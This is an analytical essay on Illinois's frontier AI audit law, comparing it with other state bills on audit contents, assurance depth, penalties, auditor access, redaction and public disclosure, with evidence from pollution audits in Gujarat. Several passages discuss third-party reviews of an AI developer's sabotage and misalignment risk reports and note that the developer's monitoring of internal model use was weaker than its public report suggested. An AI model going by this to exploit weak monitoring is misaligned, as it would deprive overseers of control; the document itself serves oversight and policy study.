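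Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether these people have enough authority and resources to do their jobs. Its examples of controls include a chief AI safety officer, a board committee that oversees catastrophic risk, and written procedures for escalating incidents. If a developer released a model before testing it, the assessment of controls could be the most useful part of the report. The list of deviations would record that the test was late, and the assessment should explain how the release went ahead without a result, for example because nobody had the power to stop it.

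It is unclear how thoroughly the auditor must test these controls. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms experienced in SOC 2, a common report on a company's security controls, could learn to do AI audits. In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The Illinois phrase "detailed assessment" could describe either, but only Type 2 testing would be likely to catch a control that was documented but failed on the day of a release.

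The other four items concern the audit itself: the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages those conflicts, the method and the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor's signature.

| Part of the report | SB 315 | HB 3506 and HB 4668 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied with the section | Whether the developer complied with its protocol | Detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply |
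| Failures to report | Material deviations | Any instances of noncompliance | Any identified instances of noncompliance |
| Recommendations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Internal controls | Yes | No | Yes |
| Audit staff and their conflicts of interest | Yes | No | No |
| Method and information reviewed | Yes | No | No |
| Lead auditor's signature | Yes | No | Yes |

Beyond this, the older bills require only the auditor's findings on unclear passages, false statements and redactions. The April 2025 version of Illinois HB 3506 no longer requires the auditor to report "ambiguous compliance". A two-page letter could satisfy either of the older bills, but it might still reveal more lapses than a long Illinois report because the auditor would have to mention every lapse it found.

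The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would add yearly third-party verification to the RAISE Act. The verifier would have to report whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk to the public or to officials were inconsistent with its own findings. The bill requires no signature, but a state office would set the minimum contents of the report by regulation.

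### What the signature certifies

The Illinois report must include "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit". The lead auditor therefore certifies the report's conclusions, for example that the developer substantially complied, but not that the developer's models are safe or its protocol good enough. The audit is only what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review.

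The auditor's signature also gives little assurance about the future. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, such as the version of the model they examined. The Illinois act does not require this or specify which months an audit covers. Since the duty to follow a protocol and the duty to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, an auditor that started work that month would have very little conduct to judge.

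Certifying the results is a stronger commitment than certifying that an audit took place. *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* requires each auditor to sign a dated statement that the audit "was completed", which could be true of a very poor audit. By contrast, an Illinois lead auditor who knowingly signed a wrong conclusion would be making a false statement.

A personal signature may improve the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that the results of financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. US accounting firms ordinarily sign this kind of report in the firm's name, so one that audits an AI developer will probably have to add an individual's signature.

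SB 1047 would also have required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The statement would have had to assess the risk that the developer could follow its protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm. Illinois requires no such statement, so nobody there has to attest that the protocol is adequate.

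### Substantial compliance and material deviations

The Illinois act does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". Courts generally use substantial compliance to mean meeting a requirement's essential purpose despite minor defects. Accountants call an error material if it could reasonably influence the people who rely on the report. For financial statements, they often start from a percentage of profit, but safety tests have no equivalent number. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US professional body for accountants, has standards for reports on compliance with laws and contracts. Under these standards, the accountant considers the nature of the requirement, how often the company broke it, and what the report's users need.

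Levi and colleagues say the report explains each deviation if the developer has not substantially complied, but the statute does not tie the explanations to noncompliance. As written, it would let an auditor conclude that a developer had substantially complied and still describe a material deviation. An accountant would usually be stricter and give a qualified opinion, such as "except for the late test, the developer complied in all material respects".

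Running a promised biological-weapons test three weeks after release is probably a material deviation. The test is one of the main protections the developer promised, and officials and the public would want to know that it was not done before release. The lack of misuse during those weeks is a weak excuse, because the rule exists to prevent a rare event. Whether the developer still substantially complied depends more on the rest of its conduct. If it tested nine other models on time, the auditor could reasonably conclude that it did. If this was its only release of the year, it broke the promise the only time it applied, and a favourable conclusion would be hard to defend.

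The case is harder when a company starts using a powerful new model in its own work without telling the state. The act requires developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it doesn't require them to report the internal deployment itself. A developer that assessed the model and kept the result to itself would breach this duty, while one that never assessed it would have nothing to summarize and would be in breach only if its protocol promised an assessment.

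The auditor should probably treat a missing summary as material if it concerned a new and more capable model, even if the omission looks like a paperwork error. The public can see that a company has released a model, but officials may have no other way to learn about the risks of one used only inside the company. A summary of an old model's risks that arrived a week late would be less serious.

Developers will sometimes fix a problem while the audit is under way. Brundage and colleagues expect this, and want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft report. A developer can send a missing summary late, but it cannot run a missed pre-release test after the model is released. In both cases the auditor should still report the original failure if it was material, since the act requires the auditor to determine whether the developer complied.

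### Which auditing standards apply

The Illinois act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the AICPA's standards for auditing financial statements. Those standards include a section on compliance audits, but it is mainly for organizations that spend government money. Read literally, the act therefore refers to rules that fit AI developers badly. Legislators probably meant whatever standards the profession accepts for this kind of work.

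The AICPA's attestation standards, which cover reports on matters other than financial statements, are a better fit. Under their section on compliance with laws and contracts, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company complied "in all material respects", which is close to the Illinois idea of substantial compliance. The company usually first states in writing that it complied, so an auditor using these standards would obtain something like the company statement in SB 1047. But only licensed accountants can issue reports under them, which would exclude a research group such as METR unless it worked under an accounting firm.

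ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is an international standard for the same kind of work. Non-accountants can use it if they follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. It could therefore suit a team led by AI specialists, although many such teams would first have to build a quality-control system.

The words "best practices" could include standards from the AI field. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Its topics include the evaluator's independence, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. An auditor could follow it alongside ISAE 3000, which covers how to gather and weigh evidence.

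SB 1047 would have required a state agency to settle these questions in binding audit regulations, issued by January 2027 and updated every year, though the first audits would have been due a year before that deadline. Illinois gives no agency this job, so the auditor chooses the standards and a court may eventually decide whether the choice was acceptable.

### How much evidence is enough

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence a conclusion is supposed to give. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the developer complied in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work and reports only that nothing came to its attention suggesting that the developer failed to comply.

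Suppose a developer's release checklist marks the biological test complete, but the test took place three weeks after the release. For limited assurance, the auditor might only interview the safety team and read the checklist. For reasonable assurance, it would probably pick a sample of releases and compare the test dates in the testing system's logs with the release dates. The auditor would then have a good chance of finding the late test, but could still miss it if that release was not in the sample.

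Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Their cost estimates are loose, and they stress the uncertainty.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
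| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous access | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

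The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it described the two highest levels as not yet feasible. It also acknowledges that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

These levels assume that the auditor also tests models, which the Illinois audit does not require, so they match the state's requirement only roughly. AAL-1 still seems too shallow for Illinois, because the auditor's main task there is to find out whether the developer followed its protocol, and an AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the developer's word for this. AAL-2 would probably be enough to find that a test was run late for a release the auditor examined. Finding a powerful model that the developer used internally and concealed might take AAL-3.

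The Illinois act does not specify an assurance level, so the developer and its auditor will settle the depth of the work in their contract, and the developer has a reason to prefer a cheaper audit. Two companies could publish reports with the same conclusion, one after three weeks of reading documents and the other after six months of checking logs. Only someone who read the description of the method could tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assurance level in every report, which the Illinois act allows.

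There is a fairly good argument that the act requires reasonable assurance anyway. It calls for an "audit", a word that accountants normally reserve for that level. It also requires the auditor to describe whether the developer complied, and a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest noncompliance does not quite do that. The AICPA's attestation standards also forbid accountants to give limited assurance on compliance with laws. ISAE 3000 permits either level, however, so the choice of standard could decide the depth of the audit. The attorney general could argue in court that a very thin audit does not meet the law's requirements, but the minimum depth will be unclear until a judge rules on it.

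The act makes it riskier to deceive an auditor because its ban on false statements covers private statements as well as public ones. If a manager knew that some tests were late but told the auditor they were all on time, the company could face a penalty. An auditor therefore has somewhat more reason to rely on what the company tells it.

### Penalties for the developer

In Illinois, a large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant version of a document the act requires, get an independent audit, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own protocol, or if it makes a false statement that the act bans. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. The emergency management agency can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file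 its yearly disclosure statement.

An adverse audit is not itself a violation, though the conduct it describes may well be. A developer whose auditor concludes that it did not substantially comply has still met its duty to have an audit, and meets its other audit duties if it publishes and transmits the report properly. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings could be used as evidence in investigations or lawsuits.

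A developer can still be penalised after a favourable audit, because the auditor judges whether the developer substantially complied, while the penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the protocol. The attorney general could sue over a late test that the auditor had considered immaterial, although a court would presumably set a low penalty for a minor lapse.

Michigan's HB 4668 limits penalties to $1 million for each violation of the sections on protocols, reports and audits, with no increase for repeat violations. Illinois's HB 3506 has the same $1 million limit but does not state whether it applies to each violation. If an audit revealed five broken promises and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty in Michigan would be $5 million. Under Illinois's SB 315, it could be $13 million if the last four counted as "subsequent" violations, though a court might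 reserve that word for violations after an earlier judgment.

The older bills are stronger in one respect, because both would let the attorney general ask a court for an order against the developer, including when its activities pose an imminent danger. SB 315's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The attorney general may have other powers to seek an order, but the act itself does not provide for one, even if an audit shows that a dangerous practice is continuing.

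These sums are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A first penalty could not exceed 0.2% of that figure, and an AAL-2 audit might cost at least as much. A developer that considered only the fine could therefore have little or no financial reason to comply, so the law depends heavily on the embarrassment of skipping an audit and the threat of larger penalties later. SB 1047 tied its main penalty to the cost of the computing used to train the model, with a cap of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. That penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so it would not usually have applied to a skipped audit.

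### Penalties for the auditor

SB 315, HB 3506 and HB 4668 set no penalty for an auditor that knowingly signs a false report. SB 315 also sets none for hiding a conflict of interest. A developer might sue a careless auditor for breach of contract, but a developer that received a flattering report has little reason to complain.

People outside the contract would find it harder to sue. Illinois law generally protects licensed accountants from negligence claims by people who were not their clients, with exceptions that include fraud.

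SB 1047 would have banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, as AB 1405 also does. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $100,000 for a repeat violation, and $10 million in total for related violations, from an auditor that intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules. The bill was poorly drafted. It set a $50,000 limit for first violations but tied it to the section on operators of large computing clusters, so the limit for an auditor's first violation is uncertain. Another clause meant for auditors cites the paragraph requiring developers to publish the report instead of the next one, which bans misrepresentation. A dishonest auditor would still have been liable under the general rule on intentional violations, but a merely careless one would not.

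New York's S. 10373 would discipline verifiers through accreditation instead of fines. From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by the state. By July 2028, the state would write rules for revoking accreditation, which could cover careless work as well as dishonesty. Only the developer could be fined for breaching the verification section.

Brundage and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that auditors will face too much liability. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, and a company could sue over an honest report that damaged its sales or share price. Some auditors might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They suggest a legal "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, as long as it does not free both auditor and developer from liability for the same harm.

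Illinois has not adopted penalties for dishonest auditors or protection for honest ones. As a result, an auditor risks much more by writing a harsh report, which could lead to a lawsuit from a wealthy client, than by writing a lenient one. A penalty limited to knowing or reckless misstatements, as in SB 1047, would reduce this imbalance without adding much risk for auditors who make honest mistakes.

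## What the auditor, the state and the public may see

The developer keeps the complete report that an Illinois auditor signs, publishes a version with sensitive passages removed, and sends the state the same redacted copy. HB 3506 and HB 4668 would let the attorney general read the complete report. All three texts give the auditor much broader access than anyone else outside the company.

| | HB 3506 (as introduced) | HB 4668 | SB 315 |
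|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor may see | Everything the developer produced to comply with the bill, and anything else reasonably necessary | Same as HB 3506 | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Limits the developer may impose on the auditor | None mentioned | None mentioned | Review on its premises; restrictions on notes, copying, keeping and removing materials; confidentiality |
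| State's access to unredacted documents | Attorney general may inspect them on request | Attorney general may inspect them on request | None provided for the audit report |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, public safety, national security, legal duties | Same as HB 3506 | The same grounds, plus the developer's cybersecurity |
| Deadline for publishing the audit report | 90 days after its completion | 90 days after its completion | 30 days after the developer receives it, with a summary |
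| How long the developer keeps the unredacted audit report | At least 5 years | At least 5 years | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |

### The auditor's access

The Illinois auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. In the earlier example, where a developer released a model on 1 March and ran its biological-weapons test on 22 March, the auditor could ask for the testing system's logs, the release approval and any messages about the delay. The act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. But a developer that refused a reasonable request would risk a penalty for not having an audit, because the auditor could decline to sign.

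"Materials" most naturally means documents and data, so it is unclear whether the auditor has a right to interview staff. The rest of the audit clause suggests that it should, because the auditor must assess whether senior staff have real power to carry out the developer's commitments, and that would be very hard to judge from an organization chart. Auditing standards also normally call for interviews. But nothing in the act obliges any particular employee to answer the auditor's questions.

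In a voluntary review, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work. The reviewers read unredacted internal material, received written answers and interviewed key employees (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For another voluntary review, of Anthropic's report on a later model, they read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the report and got answers to more than two dozen questions (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

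The Illinois act bars a developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor that a manager had backdated a test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law for protection, or repeat the report to an official.

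The older bills give the auditor a firmer right to raw test results. Both require five years of detailed test records, and because developers produce these records to comply with the bill, the auditor gets them without showing that they are necessary. SB 315 has no such rule about test records. An auditor can still ask for the results, but they may no longer exist if the developer did not commit to keeping them in its protocol.

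For models that the developer uses only internally, the Illinois auditor should at least get the records, because the protocol must cover internal use. Testing the model itself is harder to justify as part of a compliance audit, unless the developer has promised something that only a test can confirm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. The act's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly to evaluate it, so a developer could let an auditor test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

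### Security limits on the auditor

SB 315 lets a developer impose "security protocols" on its auditor, such as on-site review and limits on notes and copying, but only to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These protocols govern how the auditor handles evidence but do not limit its right to see it.

An auditor could find the late test even under strict limits on access. It could read the test log at the developer's office, see the date of 22 March, and compare it with the public release date. Checking forty releases this way would be much harder without notes. Comparing thousands of log entries would normally require running the auditor's own software on a copy of the data. An auditor that cannot take a copy has to use the developer's search tools or an extract the developer has prepared, and it would then need a way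 to confirm that the extract is complete.

A ban on keeping notes would also cause problems after the audit ended. Under accountants' standards, an auditor should keep a file that would let another experienced auditor understand what it did and why it reached its conclusion. Without that file, a lead auditor would have little evidence to defend the audit if someone challenged their signature three years later, and a new auditor would have to start over. The Illinois legislature seems to have expected auditors to keep papers, because the act protects any that reach state officials from public-records requests.

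One solution is for the auditor to keep its file locked on the developer's premises. The act permits this, but the company under audit would then hold the evidence about its own conduct. If the limits are too tight to support a conclusion, a financial auditor would qualify its opinion or refuse to give one, and an Illinois auditor could do the same. The report must in any case describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. That description could show, for example, that the auditor worked for three days in a reading room without a notebook.

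Working on the premises can also mean very deep access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have company hardware and a workspace, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team can. The article adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

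OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged similar access in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Both companies chose their own terms. The Illinois act would allow a developer to give its auditor either a staff laptop and six months of access or printed documents in a supervised room, as long as the auditor saw what was reasonably necessary.

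### The state's access

HB 3506 and HB 4668 would let the attorney general inspect the unredacted audit report, protocol and quarterly risk reports, even without suspecting a violation. The word "inspect" could allow officials to read a document at the developer's office, so the state would not have to store a copy.

Neither bill contains a public-records exemption for what the attorney general learns. If officials took copies, the developer would have to rely on whatever protection the state's general public-records law gives trade secrets.

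By contrast, the Illinois act, SB 315, exempts "any unredacted version" of the audit report held by the attorney general or the emergency management agency from the state's Freedom of Information Act, but it doesn't require the developer to give them one. The developer must send both offices the redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and give them access to the report "with redactions, upon request".

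The exemption is odd because it protects a document that the state has no stated right to receive. It might exist for copies that officials obtain by other means. The act leaves existing legal rights and remedies in place, so the attorney general could probably demand the full report in a lawsuit or under investigative powers from other statutes. The developer's duty to keep an unredacted copy would then matter a good deal, because there would be a full report to demand.

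The attorney general could also argue that a request entitles officials to a fuller version than the one they receive automatically. Otherwise the clause on requests would add almost nothing, and courts usually try to give every clause some effect. Under the act's general rule, which also governs requests, redactions must be "necessary" to protect interests such as trade secrets. A developer may need to hide a passage from competitors, but it is harder to show that it needs to hide the passage from officials who can lawfully keep it confidential. This reading would also give the exemption an obvious purpose.

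The developer has the simpler argument, since officials get the report "with redactions" under the clause. The bill's history also helps the developer. The first amendment would have given officials a nearly complete copy, but the second removed that provision, so a court could conclude that the legislature had considered fuller access and rejected it.

The exemption may also be the result of careless drafting. The same list protects employee reports made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 concerns how the act relates to other laws. Since the list has one wrong cross-reference, the exemption could easily be a leftover from an earlier plan.

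Legal commentary has not resolved the question. Latham & Watkins and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* both describe the state's copy as redacted, while Davis Wright Tremaine's alert discusses neither the state's access nor the exemption. The developer's reading seems more likely to win, but the attorney general's is reasonable enough to be worth arguing.

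If the developer is right, the attorney general, the only official who can sue over a broken protocol, will see no more of the audit report than the public does. If the developer redacted the auditor's account of the late test, for example, the attorney general would see only the developer's explanation for the redaction and would have to decide from that whether to sue.

Under the act, the emergency management agency and the attorney general receive developers' confidential summaries of risks from internal use. They must limit the summaries to staff with a specific need to know and protect them from unauthorized access, and they may withhold them from public-records requests. Since the state has to set up these protections anyway, it could have used them for complete audit reports.

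### The public's copy

The 30-day deadline in Illinois is shorter than the 90 days in HB 3506 and HB 4668, but it may be easier to postpone because it starts when the developer receives the report, not when the auditor completes it. A developer could spend months commenting on drafts before accepting a final version. The Illinois act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no date by which the auditor must finish.

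The developer also writes the "high-level summary" that it must publish with the report, and most readers will probably read only that. The summary could open with the finding of substantial compliance and mention the late test near the end, but it could not lawfully give readers a materially false impression of how well the company had followed its protocol, because the act bans misleading statements on that subject.

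The act allows "appropriate redactions" to the audit report. McDermott takes this to mean redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security. The act's general redaction rule covers the same grounds and also allows redactions needed to comply with federal or state law. It requires a redaction to be "necessary", while the older bills require it only to be "reasonably necessary".

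"Confidential business information" is a ground for restricting what the auditor does with documents, but not for redacting them. A trade secret generally has to be valuable because competitors do not know it, and its owner must have taken steps to protect it. The method a company uses to test for biological weapons might qualify, but the fact that it ran the test three weeks late would not, even if that was embarrassing. Publishing the date also seems unlikely to endanger anyone, so the developer should have to leave the late test in the public copy.

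All three texts also require the developer to describe "the character and justification" of its redactions. The two Illinois texts require this only as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so a developer could claim that even a description would reveal too much. The Michigan bill has no such exception. A useful description would be something like "two paragraphs on the questions used in the biological test, removed for public safety". A developer that wrote only "confidential information removed" would tell readers almost nothing, but none of the texts sets a minimum level of detail.

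Nobody outside the company automatically checks the redactions in the audit report before publication. The auditor examines redactions in the developer's other documents, but the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished. In Illinois, the following year's auditor could review those redactions, because the audit covers compliance with the redaction rule. The Michigan bill would also let the auditor make redactions, under the same rules as the developer.

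The retention periods also differ. Illinois requires a developer to keep the full audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. If this means a model the report covers, and the developer withdraws that model in 2031, the duty ends in 2036. If it means any of the developer's frontier models, the five years don't begin until the developer stops offering frontier models. For other documents the developer has redacted, the period is a flat five years, as in the older bills.

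### The trade-secret and security objection

In its October announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for developers to resist disclosure. Some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions", so that the public can rely on people who have seen the information withheld from it.

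The objection also applies to the auditor, who might leak secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that show the risk is real. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

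These incidents are a good argument for the Illinois limits on copying and removing documents, because files that an auditor never takes away cannot be stolen from it. They are a weak reason to show the auditor less, since the limits already deal with the main danger. The same reasoning supports letting state officials inspect a complete report on the developer's premises, as the older bills would allow. Officials could read the report there without their agency storing the full reports of every large developer, which would make the agency an attractive target.

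Commercial secrecy is a stronger argument against publication than against access by the state. A competitor can use a published training method within weeks, while an official bound by confidentiality is much less likely to pass it on. Regulators in other industries routinely handle trade secrets. A developer could reply that officials change jobs and that AI companies would pay well for such knowledge. That risk is a reason to restrict who reads the documents, as Illinois already does for summaries of internal use.

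In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their judgments. If an evaluator publishes only its conclusions, outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated well, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. This argument is especially strong in Illinois, where the developer chooses its own auditor and nobody licenses auditors.

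Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property makes some redaction unavoidable. She also sees an advantage in competitors reading the evidence, because companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish. But the same document may contain both a safety method worth copying and a way to build more capable models faster. An Illinois audit report should raise this problem less often than a risk assessment does, since most of it concerns whether the company did what it promised.

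### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgment

METR's work with Anthropic in late 2026 allows a rare comparison of what the public could read with what an outsider with more access concluded. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The public version has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including the limitations of that monitoring.

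Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had access to the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards. Examples omitted from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while trusting its monitoring too much, which would matter more as the models improved.

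This difference required little extra access. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions but prompted some minor changes to the wording and method. Outsiders still have to trust that the reviewers interpreted the examples correctly, which is the problem Cotra describes.

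An Illinois developer could probably justify withholding similar examples from its audit report. A description of how a monitoring system failed may also show how to evade it, so the cybersecurity ground for redaction would often apply. The most informative evidence about a control can therefore be the easiest to redact lawfully. Under the developer's reading of the act, state officials, like readers of Anthropic's public report, would not see the withheld examples.

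A second comparison concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible the company had exceeded that figure. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

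The public statement was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than 2, which makes it a harder case than a lie. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An Illinois auditor may have to check whether a developer has crossed a threshold in its own protocol, and a redacted report with a rounded figure might not let anyone else check it.

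METR also published its own estimate of the speed-up, and this time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

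METR's terms let it disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. The Illinois act gives an auditor no such right. Only the developer describes what it removed from the audit report, and it does so after the auditor has signed. An auditor could ask for METR's terms in its contract, but the developer could refuse, and the act's confidentiality clause might let the developer forbid the auditor to comment.

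## Do required audits work? The argument and the evidence

Illinois will not require developers' first audits until 2028, so nobody can yet measure the law's effects. Other governments have required similar audits of factories, employers and online platforms, and researchers have measured some of the results.

The case for requiring audits of AI developers has four premises:

1. Developers have reasons to overstate how well they follow their safety protocols.
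2. An outsider can find the gaps between what a developer promised and what it did.
3. Publishing those findings makes developers change their conduct.
4. The improvement is worth what the audits cost.

The need for an outside auditor depends mainly on the first premise. Even if that premise were false, an auditor could catch honest mistakes, but so could the developer's own staff.

### Reasons to overstate compliance

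Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that "the AI companies grade their own homework", according to AnIntent, a technology blog. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used the same comparison in the debate over the European Union's code of practice. A developer that admits to breaking its protocol risks a penalty and bad publicity, but if it says nothing, outsiders can rarely detect the breach.

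Some supporters point to the poor marks that watchdogs give AI companies. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. In a Midas Project tracker of voluntary safety commitments, only Anthropic scored above a C. These grades are weak evidence for the first premise, because a company can get a low mark for promising or disclosing little, without overstating anything.

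METR's judgment that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its public risk report suggested is better evidence, though it is only one case.

The Mackinac Center objects that Michigan's AI bills mostly penalize conduct that is already illegal, such as fraud. A similar objection applies in Illinois, where the act already bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But that ban has little effect if nobody can detect the false statements. It also does little about a company that sincerely interprets its own vague promises in its favour, as OpenAI's critics accused it of doing over GPT-5.3-Codex. I think the first premise is the easiest of the four to accept.

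### Whether an outsider can find the gaps

The most authoritative support for outside checks comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom's expert group released in June 2025. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the report promotes a "trust, but verify" approach and does not endorse any particular bill.

The report supports the Illinois kind of audit only indirectly. CSIS describes its proposal as third-party model evaluations, which are not compliance audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection turned the recommendation into a compliance audit. An expert who thinks outsiders should test models for dangerous abilities might see much less value in having them check a company's records.

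TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objects to required audits because the state would be asking private companies to make highly subjective safety judgments without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, which draws on Associated Press reporting.

Whether a safeguard was "adequate" is subjective, but some of the auditor's questions are factual, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model. Illinois mostly requires auditors to answer factual questions, although they must still judge which failures are material. Auditors also lack agreed methods, as the law's opponents argued. But even when a question is factual and the method is settled, an auditor who has a reason to give a false answer may do so.

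### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Under the ordinary system, a plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules look strict, and they include four safeguards that Illinois lacks. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that files an inaccurate report can lose its certificate.

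Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010, on a sample of all 473 eligible plants in two regions of the state. To find out whether auditors told the truth, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors visited.

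Auditors in the ordinary system often reported false results. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers put 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. From this gap, Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

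For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

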